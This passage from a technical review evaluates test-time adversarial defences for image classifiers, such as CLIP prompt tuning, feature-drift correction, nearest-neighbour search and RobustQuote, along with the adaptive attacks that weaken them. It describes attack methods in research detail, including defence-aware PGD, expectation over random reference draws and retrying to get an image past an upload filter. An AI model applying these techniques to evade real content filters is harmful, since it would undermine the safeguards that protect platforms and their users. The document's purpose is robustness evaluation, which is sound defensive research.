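The vectors $t_c$ serve as prototypes, although they come from words instead of averaged images. They have several advantages as references. They involve no random draw, someone who alters the image can't alter them, and adding a missing class takes one sentence. But CLIP on its own has practically no robustness. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) reports that its average accuracy over 13 datasets falls from 62.57% on clean images to 0.11% under ten steps of PGD at an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The attack moves the image's features towards a wrong prototype, so keeping the prototypes clean doesn't prevent it.

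Pulling the attacked features towards the prototypes doesn't help either. Suppose a defence replaces $z$ with an average of the prototypes, weighted by their similarity to $z$ as in Zhao and Cho's retrieval network. If every pair of prototypes has the same similarity $\rho$, the new score of class $c$ is

$$\sum_k w_k\, t_k\!\cdot t_c=\rho+(1-\rho)\,w_c$$

The final prediction is the class with the largest weight, which is the class CLIP had already predicted. A partial pull gives the same prediction. In practice some prototypes are closer together than others, so the prediction might change, but the change would reflect similarities between class names rather than what the picture shows.

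The same argument applies to prototypes made by averaging images, if the defence compares them with the input using the classifier's own features. These prototypes could add useful information at an earlier layer, where the perturbation has done less damage, as DkNN's neighbours did. They would also bring back the sensitivity to the choice of examples that Agarwal and colleagues found in few-shot learning. Text prototypes avoid this sensitivity, but they depend on wording, and users often adapt the sentence to the dataset ("a photo of a beagle, a type of pet").

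A correction therefore needs information about the input that the attack has not overwritten. The CLIP defences below try to get it from dataset statistics or altered copies of the input.

### Matching an image's features to stored statistics

*TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the statistics of a whole dataset as the reference. Its defence, test-time adversarial prompt tuning, leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adjusts a prompt, here a short series of learned vectors inserted among the tokens that the encoders process. Changing the prompt changes the features at every later layer.

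The defender prepares two prompts in advance on ImageNet, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. With each prompt in place, the defender computes the mean and variance of ImageNet features at every layer and stores them. For each new image, TAPT then does the following:

1. It makes 63 random crops and flips, which with the original gives 64 views.
2. It keeps the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, which are the six or so on which CLIP is most confident.
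3. It computes the mean $\mu_\ell$ and variance $\sigma^2_\ell$ of these views' features at each layer $\ell$.
4. It takes one optimisation step on the prompt, starting from the adversarially trained one.
5. It classifies the image and resets the prompt.

The optimisation step reduces the loss

$$J=H+\alpha\,A_{\text{robust}}+(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{clean}}$$

$$A_{\text{clean}}=\frac1D\sum_{\ell=1}^{D}\sum_i\Big(|\mu_{\ell,i}-m_{\ell,i}|+|\sigma^2_{\ell,i}-v_{\ell,i}|\Big)$$

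where $D$ is the number of layers, $i$ runs over the features of a layer, and $m$ and $v$ are the stored clean means and variances. $A_{\text{robust}}$ has the same form but uses the statistics from the adversarially trained prompt. $H$ is the entropy of the average prediction, so it falls when the views agree confidently on one class. It doesn't matter to this term whether the class is the right one.

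Wang and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as a balance. At 0 the prompt follows the clean statistics, which may reduce robustness, and at 1 it follows the robust ones, which may reduce clean accuracy. They use 0.5. Because the loss adds up absolute differences, this setting pulls outlying features into the range between the two references but doesn't favour any value within it. For example, if the mean of one feature is 1.0 in the clean statistics and 1.4 in the robust ones, an input mean of 2.0 contributes 0.8 to the loss, while any value from 1.0 to 1.4 contributes 0.2. When $\alpha$ is above 0.5, the loss is lowest at the robust mean, and when it is below 0.5, the loss is lowest at the clean mean. For a single feature, then, changing $\alpha$ moves the minimum abruptly at 0.5 rather than gradually.

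*TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the successor to TAPT, replaces the single prompt with a mixture of five. A small routing network weights the prompts differently for each image, and the method increases the number of views to 256. The stored statistics still come from ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255, for a medium-sized CLIP model (ViT-B/16). DTD consists of photographs of textures and EuroSAT of satellite images, so both are quite different from ImageNet.

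| Version | ImageNet | DTD | EuroSAT | Average of 11 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.4% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| TAPT's starting prompt, not adjusted | 24.3% | 18.9% | 10.0% | 22.7% |
| TAPT | 50.0% | 32.4% | 36.2% | 48.1% |
| TAME's starting prompts, not adjusted | 28.0% | 20.2% | 11.3% | 25.7% |
| TAME | 61.7% | 36.3% | 26.5% | 51.6% |

On clean images, TAPT scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 48.3% on EuroSAT. TAME scored 68.7% on ImageNet, 41.4% on DTD and 47.2% on EuroSAT, with an average of 63.4%. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *AGC*, report 44.4% on DTD and 42.2% on EuroSAT for the same model without a defence. Statistics from everyday photographs evidently didn't ruin classification of EuroSAT's clean satellite images.

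Most of TAME's gain in robust accuracy seems to come from the stored statistics. In an ablation on ImageNet, the entropy term alone raised robust accuracy from 25.3% to 30.5%, while the alignment terms, which use the statistics, raised it to 57.6% on their own. Together they reached 61.7%. But the statistics came from ImageNet, so it is the most favourable dataset for testing them.

The effect is less clear on datasets that are less like ImageNet. One way to compare datasets is by how much of the gap between the unadjusted prompts' robust accuracy and the defence's own clean accuracy the adjustment closes. TAME closes 83% of this gap on ImageNet, the highest share among the eleven datasets, 76% on DTD, and 42% on EuroSAT, the lowest. This pattern would be expected if the match between the references and the input mattered. But TAPT, which uses statistics from the same dataset, closes 62%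 of the gap on ImageNet and 68% on EuroSAT. Distance from ImageNet therefore can't fully explain TAME's poor result on EuroSAT's satellite images, and the mixture of prompts may also contribute.

Wang and colleagues say that CLIP's own training data would be the ideal source, but it is not public, so they use ImageNet instead. Neither paper tests any other source. Using statistics from satellite images for EuroSAT, or from random web pictures for every dataset, would show whether the content of the references matters or whether almost any reasonable target would work.

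The attacks in these tests target the model, and neither paper reports one that targets the prompt adjustment. This may matter, because AutoAttack is stronger than PGD against undefended CLIP, leaving an average accuracy of 0.1% instead of 4.5%, but appears weaker against TAPT. With TAPT, accuracy on ImageNet is 55.1% under AutoAttack and 50.0% under PGD, and on EuroSAT it is 44.4% and 36.2%. A plausible reason is that AutoAttack's perturbations fit the undefended model more closely and transfer less well to the adjusted prompt.

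### When matching means and variances fails

In *Limitations of Post-hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) examined a simpler relative of this method, which aligns a trained network's normalisation statistics with new data. They studied ordinary changes in the data, not attacks. The alignment helped significantly with only a narrow set of changes, and it lowered accuracy in several settings.

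An invented example shows how matching can go wrong. Suppose a single feature equals 3 for every cat and 1 for every dog, and the decision boundary is at 2. In a reference dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the feature has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.

If the test images are all cats, their mean is 3. Matching it to the reference mean moves every cat to 2, which is on the boundary, and removes the information the classifier needs. The means differ because of the mix of classes, even though no image was attacked. TAPT always faces this problem because it computes its statistics from views of one image, which usually belongs to one class.

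Matching the mean and variance can also miss an attack completely. If an attacker moves every cat to 1 and every dog to 3, all the predictions are wrong, but the mean is still 2 and the variance is still 1. Both statistics describe the data as a whole, so they don't show which image ended up where.

Comparing variances is also a problem for TAPT, because ImageNet's variance includes the differences between a thousand classes, whereas six crops of one photograph probably vary much less. Even a clean ImageNet photograph should therefore have a sizeable alignment loss, so a large loss isn't evidence of an attack. TAPT limits the possible damage by taking only one small step and by changing the prompt instead of the features. When Wang and colleagues let the changes accumulate over the whole test without a reset, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.48%. A reference that a defence updates from incoming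 images could deteriorate in a similar way.

### Using altered copies of the attacked image

An altered copy of the input always shows the same subject as the input. Rotating or warping the image is meant to disrupt the perturbation, which the attacker tuned to exact pixel positions, without changing what the image shows.

ATAC, the defence of Su and Balogh, makes five copies: a mirror image and rotations of 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. Write $f$ for the features of the input and $f_i$ for those of copy $i$. ATAC computes the drift of each copy and the average drift:

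$$d_i=f_i-f,\qquad \bar d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i$$

It then measures how well the drifts agree in direction, and corrects the features only if they agree closely:

$$\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(d_i,\bar d),\qquad f^{*}=f+7\,\bar d\ \text{ if }\tau>0.85,\quad\text{otherwise } f^{*}=f$$

CLIP classifies $f^*$ in the usual way. (The printed formulas define the drift as $f-f_i$, which would push the features away from the copies. That contradicts the paper's explanation and is the opposite of what two closely related defences do, so it is probably a slip, and the formulas here reverse it.)

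The threshold of 0.85 is less strict than it may look, because even five drifts of equal length in completely unrelated directions have $\tau=1/\sqrt5$, about 0.45, since each is part of the average. Reaching 0.85 requires an average similarity of about 0.65 between pairs of drifts. Su and Balogh found that attacked images usually have consistent drifts and clean images have scattered ones, so $\tau$ separates the two almost perfectly when the attacker is unaware of it.

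ATAC corrects the input's features $f$ with the weighted average from earlier, $(1-\lambda)f+\lambda r$, where the reference $r$ is the average of the copies' features. But it sets the pull strength $\lambda$ to 7, far outside the usual range of 0 to 1. This gives the input's own features a weight of −6, so the correction moves them in the direction of $r$ and well past it.

A two-dimensional example shows why that helps. Let the first number be the evidence for cat and the second the evidence for dog. An attacked cat picture has features (0.60, 0.80), and its altered copies average (0.70, 0.71), which is still narrowly classified as dog. The drift from the attacked features to the average is (0.10, −0.09). Adding seven times this drift to the attacked features gives (1.30, 0.17), which is clearly cat. Averaging the copies undoes only part of the attack, but the drift gives the direction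 of the correction. An older defence, which averages the predictions over nine altered copies, reached an average robust accuracy of 8.6% in Su and Balogh's tests.

Under a PGD attack at 4/255 aimed at CLIP alone, ATAC averaged 80.9% robust accuracy over the 13 datasets, compared with 33.1% for the best competing defence. Clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points to 60.2%. ATAC is also fast, taking 18 seconds for 1,000 images. Undefended CLIP took 4 seconds, and the best competitor took more than 15 minutes because it optimises a prompt for every image.

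A robust accuracy 20 points above clean accuracy can't be what it seems. By definition, a system is never more accurate under the worst allowed perturbation than under none. The explanation is the label leak that *ReACT-CLIP* identified, which lets a correction succeed even on pictures that CLIP normally gets wrong. Su and Balogh tested this directly on six datasets with attacks that reveal less about the label:

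| Attack on CLIP, unaware of the defence | ATAC's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard PGD, budget 4/255 | 81.4% |
| The same with a budget of 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| PGD that stops as soon as CLIP is wrong | 54.1% |
| Attack that moves the features as far as possible, ignoring the label | 37.5% |
| Attack towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |

In the second row, accuracy rises even though the attacker may change every colour value by half its full range. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows. The figures in the first two rows therefore measure how well ATAC reverses one particular attack rather than true robust accuracy.

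Su and Balogh also designed two defence-aware attacks, which is more than most papers in this group have done. The first is meant to keep the drifts scattered so that the correction never starts. The second makes the drifts agree so that the correction does start, while maximising the loss of the corrected prediction. ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets fell from 76.7% to 24.3% under the first attack and to 7.2% under the second. On EuroSAT, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 6.3%. Some protection remains, since undefended CLIP's accuracy is near zero, but these attacks used only ten steps, and a longer one might well remove more.

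### Three related corrections

Like ATAC, AGC (adaptive geodesic correction) moves CLIP's features past the average of the copies. Li and colleagues use 32 copies, all with random changes of perspective, as if someone had photographed the picture from an angle. CLIP compares directions and ignores lengths, so AGC moves the features along an arc on a sphere:

$$\tilde z=\cos(\beta\theta)\,z+\sin(\beta\theta)\,u$$

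where $\theta$ is the angle between the input and the copies' average, and $u$ is the direction of the arc. The coefficient $\beta$ plays the part of pull strength, with 1 landing exactly on the average. It ranges from 0.45, for inputs that look clean, to 2.25, for inputs that lie far from copies that agree with each other. So even an image that looks perfectly clean moves nearly halfway.

On eight datasets with the smallest of three CLIP models, AGC's clean accuracy was 56.7%, compared with 57.4% for the undefended model. Its robust accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 was 82.9%, compared with 40.0% for simply averaging the predictions for the same kind of copies. The label leak was most extreme on satellite images, where AGC correctly classified 30.0% of clean EuroSAT images and 93.4% of attacked ones. Li and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat the correction.

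*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents directional bias-guided defence (DBD), which measures the agreement between drifts with the same average cosine as ATAC. DBD moves the features past the copies' average when agreement is high, and exactly to the average (a pull strength of 1) when it is low, where ATAC would leave them unchanged. The attacker in this study has full access to CLIP but doesn't know about the defence. Liu and colleagues justify this by noting that CLIP's weights are public while defences usually run in private. They also found higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones, and take this as evidence that perturbations contain information about the true class. That is a fair reading, but the perturbations contain this information because an attacker unaware of the defence had no reason to hide it.

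*ZeroPur* (Bi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) corrects the pixels of images for ordinary classifiers. It blurs the attacked image and makes small changes to the unblurred image to bring its features closer to those of the blurred copy, then repeats this with a newly blurred copy. Blurred images are hard to classify, so matching them has limited benefit. A second stage therefore continues in the direction the first one found, measured at several layers of the network, with a penalty meant to stop clean images from changing too much. Like ATAC, ZeroPur goes beyond an imperfect reference, but it has to compute gradients for every image. This places it in the family of defences that Croce and colleagues re-tested with disappointing results, although it appeared too late to be among the nine they tested.

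### The choice of alterations takes the place of the choice of references

None of these four defences needs a stored collection of clean images, so there is no pool to build, match to the task or protect. Someone still has to choose the alterations, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Su and Balogh tried five sets on samples from five datasets, under PGD at 4/255 aimed at CLIP alone:

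| Copies used by ATAC | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Mirror image and four fixed rotations (the standard set) | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| Mirror image and four uneven rotations | 64.8% | 76.7% |
| Flips and rotations, each applied with a probability of one half | 65.2% | 33.1% |
| Two flips and eight rotations | 65.3% | 66.4% |
| Five random changes of colour, brightness or contrast | 65.0% | 2.7% |

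Robust accuracy ranges from 2.7% to 76.7%, a wider spread than Dubey and colleagues found with any change of database. Clean accuracy varies by about half a percentage point, so testing on clean images would not reveal a useless set. Doubling the number of copies made the results worse, whereas with databases of real images, more neighbours generally helped until the gain levelled off.

Li and colleagues found something similar on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. Mixing other alterations with the changes of perspective, while keeping the total at 64 copies, clearly lowered robust accuracy but left clean accuracy roughly stable. They suggest that different alterations pull the features in inconsistent directions. Robust accuracy was highest when the distortion was moderate, because weak distortion leaves the perturbation intact and strong distortion damages the picture.

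There is little agreement about which alterations are best. ATAC uses rotations, AGC uses perspective changes and ZeroPur uses blurring. Liu and colleagues combine many kinds, including crops, compression, added noise and blurring, and keep the copies on which CLIP is most confident. Su and Balogh warn that noise and blurring may be unsuitable because they move CLIP's features too much. Such a mixture may work because of the filter in DBD, or the best choice may depend on the model and the attack.

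The way researchers choose alterations adds to the doubt. Li and colleagues ranked theirs by how far each one moved attacked features towards the correct class, which requires the true labels and a particular attack. Bi and colleagues chose blurring after comparing several simple alterations on attacked images. In both cases, the alterations suit perturbations made without taking them into account. An attacker who includes the same rotations or blurring in the attack can look for a perturbation that still works after them, and Su and Balogh suspect that their more successful attack works this way.

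ATAC's standard copies also involve no randomness, so an attacker who knows the five alterations can compute the exact references that the defence will use, and can change all of them by changing the image. A pool of real photographs at least contains pictures that the attacker didn't make.

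## Does the protection survive an attacker who knows about the references?

The answer depends on how much the attacker knows, and four levels of knowledge matter here.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defence | Attack the classifier alone and hope the result carries over | Main tests of the web-scale defence |
| The method only | Imitate the defence with other references | Web-scale defence, attacked with a separate database |
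| The method and the pool | Optimise the attack over many possible draws | Re-evaluation of Mixup Inference |
| The exact draw | Attack the system as if it were a fixed network | RobustQuote with known references |

Some defences have fewer levels of attacker knowledge to consider. A nearest-neighbour search normally returns the same references for the same image, just as ATAC's alterations are fixed, so anyone who has the pool and the search features can work out which references will be used. The choice can stay secret from someone who has the pool only if the defence draws its references at random.

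### Two attacks on the web-scale database

Dubey and colleagues designed two attacks on their own defence. In both, the attacker searches an "attack database" to imitate the defender's search, finds 50 neighbours and takes ten steps. The first attack adds a term for the neighbours to ordinary PGD:

$$x \leftarrow x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\Big[\nabla_x L(h(x),y)+\gamma\sum_{x'}\nabla_{x'}L(h(x'),y)\Big]$$

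Here $h$ is the classifier, $x'$ runs over the 50 neighbours, $\varepsilon$ is the step size and $\gamma$ is 0.05. The added term contains the directions that would make the classifier misjudge the neighbours. But the attacker can't change the neighbours, so the term helps the attacker only if the resulting perturbation happens to make the search return other images.

The second attack targets the search directly. It tries to increase $\sum_{x'}\|g(x')-g(x)\|_2^2$, where $g$ gives the search features, so that the original neighbours are no longer the nearest. (The printed formula takes the gradient with respect to the neighbours, which is probably a slip, since only the input can change.)

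Dubey and colleagues first gave the attacker access to the classifier, the feature network and the defender's database of a billion images. They plotted accuracy against attack strength for both attacks and concluded that the defence is ineffective in this setting.

They then tested partial knowledge of the database, using the second attack and a defence database of 500 million images. In one experiment, the attacker had a random part of the defender's images, and accuracy fell as that part grew. The attacker's database and its overlap with the defender's grew together, so either could have caused the drop. In the other experiment, both sides had 500 million images and only the proportion they shared varied. Accuracy fell rapidly as the overlap grew, but the defence remained effective when the overlap was small.

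For this attack, another database of the same size is a poor substitute for the defender's own. Dubey and colleagues accept that keeping the database secret is insecure against an attacker with full knowledge, but think it may be practical because few people could obtain the same hundreds of millions of images. That reasoning doesn't apply to the ImageNet training set or YFCC-100M, which anyone can download.

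The overlap experiment may also overstate the value of secrecy. The attack pushes an image away from particular neighbours, so it matters whether the defender's database contains the same ones. An attacker could instead push a cat's features towards those of dogs, which neither of the two attacks does. The attacker could estimate roughly where dogs lie among the search features from a modest collection of dog photographs, and the defender's database presumably has many dogs in the same region.

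### Better attacks on nearest-neighbour search

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN), which counts neighbours' labels at every layer, is difficult to attack for a different reason. A training image either is or isn't among the 75 nearest, so a tiny change to the input usually leaves the vote unchanged and doesn't show the attacker how to alter the image. Papernot and McDaniel tried to get round this by moving the input's first-layer features towards those of a single image from another class, hoping that its features in later layers would move towards that image's too.

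Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the abrupt cut-off with a smooth one:

$$\min_{\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\ell} w_i\,s\big(\|f_\ell(x_i)-f_\ell(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta_\ell\big),\qquad s(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4u}}$$

$f_\ell$ gives the features at layer $\ell$, and $\eta_\ell$ is the average distance from a training image to its 75th-nearest neighbour. The function $s$ is close to 0 for a training image well inside that distance and close to 1 for one well outside it. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for images of the attacker's class and −1 for images of the true class, so the attack brings images of the attacker's class inside that distance and pushes images of the true class outside it. In practice, Sitawarin and Wagner chose 75 training images, all from one wrong class. The attacked image doesn't have to match any of them exactly, as long as enough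 become its neighbours.

The attacker knew the network, the training images, the number of neighbours and the images used to calibrate credibility. On handwritten digits (MNIST), DkNN's clean accuracy was 98.83%. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, accuracy fell to 88.91% under Papernot and McDaniel's attack and to 17.44% under the new one. At 0.3, the new attack reduced it to 0%. These budgets are far larger than 8/255, but they are common for MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white.

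In one example from Sitawarin and Wagner, most of the attacked image's neighbours at the first layer still belong to the correct class, while almost all those at the last layer belong to the attacker's class. This fits DkNN's premise that early layers resist perturbation better, but wrong-class neighbours from the later layers outnumber the correct ones.

The attacker may not need the individual training images. Sitawarin and Wagner also moved each digit in a straight line towards the average image of another class until DkNN misclassified it. This cut accuracy to 13.13%, although the changes were larger and easier to see.

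A later attack did more damage on photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, measured the image's average similarity to its nearest references in each class, and lowered the share of the true class. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, with an adversarially trained network and five neighbours:

| Layers that DkNN searches | Accuracy under the 2019 attack | Accuracy under the 2022 attack |
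|---|---|---|
| Third block | 60.7% | 35.1% |
| Fourth block | 50.8% | 36.7% |
| Both | 54.9% | 41.0% |

Hiding the choice of layer gave little protection. When DkNN searched only the third block and the attacker targeted only the fourth, accuracy was 49.0%, but an attacker who targeted both blocks reduced it to 38.6%.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether each image's 50 nearest references all had the same class before the attack. This was true of 87% of the images that survived and 23% of those that did not. An image deep inside a group of references from its own class is therefore much safer than one near the edge.

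### The web-scale defence on handwritten digits

In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) improved their earlier attack and tried it on a small version of the web-scale defence, which they rebuilt for MNIST with the training digits as the database, 50 neighbours and equal weights. In the earlier attack, they chose the target images once, at the start. In the new one, they choose them again as the input moves, update the cut-off distance, and start from several points.

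They measured the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation needed to cause an error, so higher numbers are better for the defender. They used 100 test digits that each system had classified correctly.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Carlini-Wagner attack | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.8% | 1.40 | – | – |
| Ordinary network with DkNN | 98.8% | – | 1.99 | 1.75 |
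| Ordinary network with web-scale design | 98.4% | – | 2.01 | 1.26 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.5% | 2.83 | – | – |
| Adversarially trained network with DkNN | 97.7% | – | 2.68 | 2.46 |
| Adversarially trained network with web-scale design | 96.8% | – | 2.70 | 2.40 |

Under the 2019 attack, the web-scale design seemed to make the ordinary network about 44% harder to fool, but the better attack removed that advantage. The remaining difference between 1.26 and 1.40 is hard to interpret because the two figures come from different attacks. DkNN kept some of its advantage, but neither neighbour search did better than adversarial training alone.

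Sitawarin and Wagner caution that these results don't prove the web-scale defence would fail on ImageNet. A set of 60,000 digits can't reproduce any protection that comes from having a billion varied photographs. Still, their attack is better designed than the two that Dubey and colleagues used, so the published ImageNet results probably overestimate how much protection remains against an attacker with full knowledge.

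DkNN also reports credibility, so a defender could reject predictions that score too low. In the 2019 tests, rejecting everything below 0.1 lowered accuracy on clean digits to 91.15% and still let through 28% of the adversarial images at a budget of 0.2. In the 2020 tests, though, high credibility was much harder for an $L_2$ attacker to achieve than a wrong label, at least on digits. When Sitawarin and Wagner required about 98% of the neighbours to come from the attacker's class, the average perturbation rose from 1.75 to 3.39 and became clearly visible.

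### RobustQuote with known references

RobustQuote draws its references at random, so Lemarchant and colleagues could compare an attacker who knows the exact draw with one who doesn't. When the attacker had the same reference images as the defender, accuracy under PGD and the Carlini-Wagner loss fell by 3.8 to 12.8 points, to within 0.8 points of the same adversarially trained network without references.

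Almost all of the gain under these attacks therefore depended on the attacker not knowing which references were drawn. Lemarchant and colleagues acknowledge that the method is neutralised when the attacker knows the draw. They also take the result as proof that the references don't introduce new weaknesses. The result supports that claim, but a comparison based on a few attacks is too limited to prove it.

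AutoAttack did similar damage without knowing which references were drawn. RobustQuote's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 12.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under the other attacks, and on ImageNette it was 7.5 points lower. The paper's averages imply about 47% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Each AutoAttack attempt faces a newly drawn set of references, so a success may be due partly to a better perturbation and partly to an unlucky set.

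### Attacking the average draw

A defence has obfuscated gradients when an attack fails because it can't find a good direction, even though a harmful perturbation exists. DkNN's abrupt cut-off caused this problem, and a smooth approximation let the attack find a direction. Randomness can also cause it, since the gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next.

One warning sign is an attack that gets no stronger with more steps, and Lemarchant and colleagues acknowledge that RobustQuote shows this symptom under PGD. They argue against obfuscation with further tests:

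- A budget of 128/255 cut accuracy to 2.84%, so the gradients do lead to stronger perturbations.
- Square, an attack that uses no gradients, did less damage than PGD in 1,000 iterations.
- Perturbations made on other networks also did less damage than PGD.
- A version of PGD aimed at a chosen wrong class did more damage than ordinary PGD, which Lemarchant and colleagues attribute to its focus on a single reference.

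These tests suggest that the gradients are useful for a given draw, but they don't show how well an attack that accounts for the randomness would work. The Square result is particularly hard to interpret. Square keeps a change if the classifier's scores move in the right direction, and if every query triggers a new draw, the scores also move for reasons unrelated to the change.

The standard answer to randomness is expectation over transformation, which looks for a single perturbation that works well on average:

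$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}L\big(F(x+\delta,R_j),\,y\big)$$

The attacker draws $n$ sets of references $R_1,\dots,R_n$ from the pool, averages their gradients, takes a step, and repeats this with new sets.

Lemarchant and colleagues rule out a blind search for the references because there are $5{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{37}$, possible draws (the paper prints $10^{36}$). But an attacker who targets the average draw doesn't need to guess the references, because a sample of draws is enough to estimate that average.

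Suppose that the gradient for one pixel is normally distributed over all possible draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw gives the wrong sign about 37% of the time. The average of 30 draws gives the wrong sign about 3% of the time, whether there are a thousand possible draws or $10^{37}$. The difficulty of the attack therefore depends on how much the gradients vary between draws, and hardly at all on the number of combinations.

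The pool contains only about 50,000 images, and an attacker could compute their class tokens once and reuse them, just as a defender could.

*RobustQuote* mentions expectation-based attacks and recommends having plenty of images in each class to protect against them, but it doesn't report testing one, and neither reviewer asked for such a test. Running one would have been feasible. RobustQuote takes 170 milliseconds to classify 64 images, so classifying them and computing a gradient might take about half a second. An attack with 100 steps and 30 draws per step would then take roughly 25 minutes for 64 images, or under three days for the whole CIFAR-10 test set on one graphics card.

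An attacker who knows which references will be drawn can tailor the perturbation to them, and so should do at least as well as one who needs a single perturbation for all draws. If the attacks in the known-draw test were close to the best possible, an attack on the average over draws would remove at most the 3.8 to 12.8 points that they removed, but how much of that is unknown. Attacking the average removed nearly all of Mixup Inference's gain, but those references carried little information about the input's class.

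In the review record of *RobustQuote*, one reviewer raised the loss of accuracy when the attacker knows the references. Lemarchant and colleagues replied that the server should choose the references after the user submits the image, which they consider trivial for an online service. This is a reasonable assumption about who controls the draw, and it would stop users from submitting their own references. But an attacker could still attack the average, because that doesn't require knowing the server's draw.

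### How retries weaken a random defence

A random draw also gives the attacker a new chance with every attempt. Suppose an attacked image is classified correctly on 90% of draws. If the draws are independent, it survives $n$ attempts with probability $0.9^n$:

| Attempts | Probability that every prediction is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

The attacker can submit the same file repeatedly and doesn't need to know the references. RobustQuote shares one draw of references across a batch, so ten copies in one batch count as a single attempt, but ten separate submissions may get ten different draws.

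Average accuracy alone doesn't show how much an attacker gains by retrying. RobustQuote classified 60.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 100 steps of PGD. Ten attempts with the same perturbations would leave that figure at 60.1% if the draw of references never mattered, but would cut it to 0.6% if every image had an independent 60.1% chance of being classified correctly on each draw. The result under AutoAttack, about 47%, is much closer to 60.1% than to 0.6%, which suggests that most of the correct predictions don't depend on which references are drawn.

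How much retries help an attacker depends on the application. Someone trying to get a prohibited picture past an upload filter needs only one success, so a single bad draw of references can be enough. An occasional bad draw doesn't help an attacker whose image must fool the system every time. Averaging predictions over several draws reduces the role of luck, but it also makes the system more predictable to an attacker.

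### Nine defences that optimise at prediction time

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences, and their results suggest that such disappointments are common. The study excluded defences that only randomise, so its results don't apply directly to Mixup Inference or RobustQuote, but testing those two raises much the same problems.

Five of the nine were built on a network that was already robust. The table gives their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

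| What the defence does at prediction time | Time compared with the base network | Base network alone | Originally reported | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a layer that solves a differential equation | 2 times | 53.9% | 57.8% | 52.2% |
| Changes the image to raise the loss for all classes at once | 46 times | 63.0% | 65.7% | 61.0% |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the first prediction | 8 times | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% |
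| Changes the image until a second network no longer judges it to be attacked | 40 times | 49.3% | 52.7% | 43.8% |
| Changes the image using altered copies and additional images | 407 times | 59.4% | 63.8% | 58.4% |

None of the five improved on its base network, and four made it weaker. The other four defences raised robust accuracy, but their base networks had only between 0% and 7.7% to begin with. The best of these four, the noise-based purifier described earlier, was still much less robust than a good adversarially trained network.

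The defence in the last row is the closest to this report's subject because it uses additional images. It changes the input so that altered copies of the input have features similar to each other and different from those of the additional images. The original paper is unclear about where those images come from, but in the released code they are altered views of other images in the same batch, which the attacker may also have perturbed. Croce and colleagues let the attacker change the whole batch and averaged the gradients over 16 random runs. Without any randomness, the defence's accuracy was 56.4%, so the randomness added only about 2 points.

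They then built a version that kept the additional images separate and hidden from the attacker. It still didn't improve on the base network, even against perturbations made for that network and simply transferred. Keeping references clean and secret therefore doesn't help if the correction uses them poorly. However, the main re-test used batches of 50 images instead of 512 to save memory, which may have weakened the defence.

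Part of the original overestimate came from how researchers used AutoAttack. By default, AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever it fails or the classifier was already wrong. If researchers run it on a robust base network and pass the results to the defended system, many of the "attacked" images are clean. AutoAttack also stops strengthening a perturbation once the base network is wrong, so a correction may undo the attack. Stopping early may also help explain why TAPT, the defence that adjusts CLIP's prompt, scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD.

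Croce and colleagues recommend attacking the full system and either averaging over the randomness or fixing it at each step. Lemarchant and colleagues' known-draw test is a version of fixing the randomness. Later evaluations have followed a similar pattern, including the 2022 attack on DkNN and Su and Balogh's attack on their own defence, ATAC.

Croce and colleagues still think the approach could work, and suggest that a defence's extra computation might become an advantage if it adds even more to the attacker's. An attack that averages over 30 draws does take about 30 times as much computation as one that uses a single draw. But the attacker only needs that computation for the images they choose to attack, while the defender has to process the references for every prediction, including those on clean images.

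## How should references be chosen, kept clean and tested?

A defender has little control over what an attacker learns, but can choose how many references the defence consults and which examples go into the pool. Researchers have proved results about both choices for the simplest reference-based classifier, which gives an input the most common label among its $k$ nearest labelled examples.

### How many neighbours are enough?

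*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) studies this classifier with two classes. It defines an input's robustness radius as its distance from the nearest point that gets a different prediction, so no smaller perturbation can change the prediction. The classifier's astuteness at $r$ is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a radius of at least $r$. Astuteness is equivalent to robust accuracy measured with a perfect attack.

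Their first result is about regions where examples in almost the same position sometimes have different labels. If $k$ stays fixed while the number of examples grows, the robustness radius in such a region shrinks to zero.

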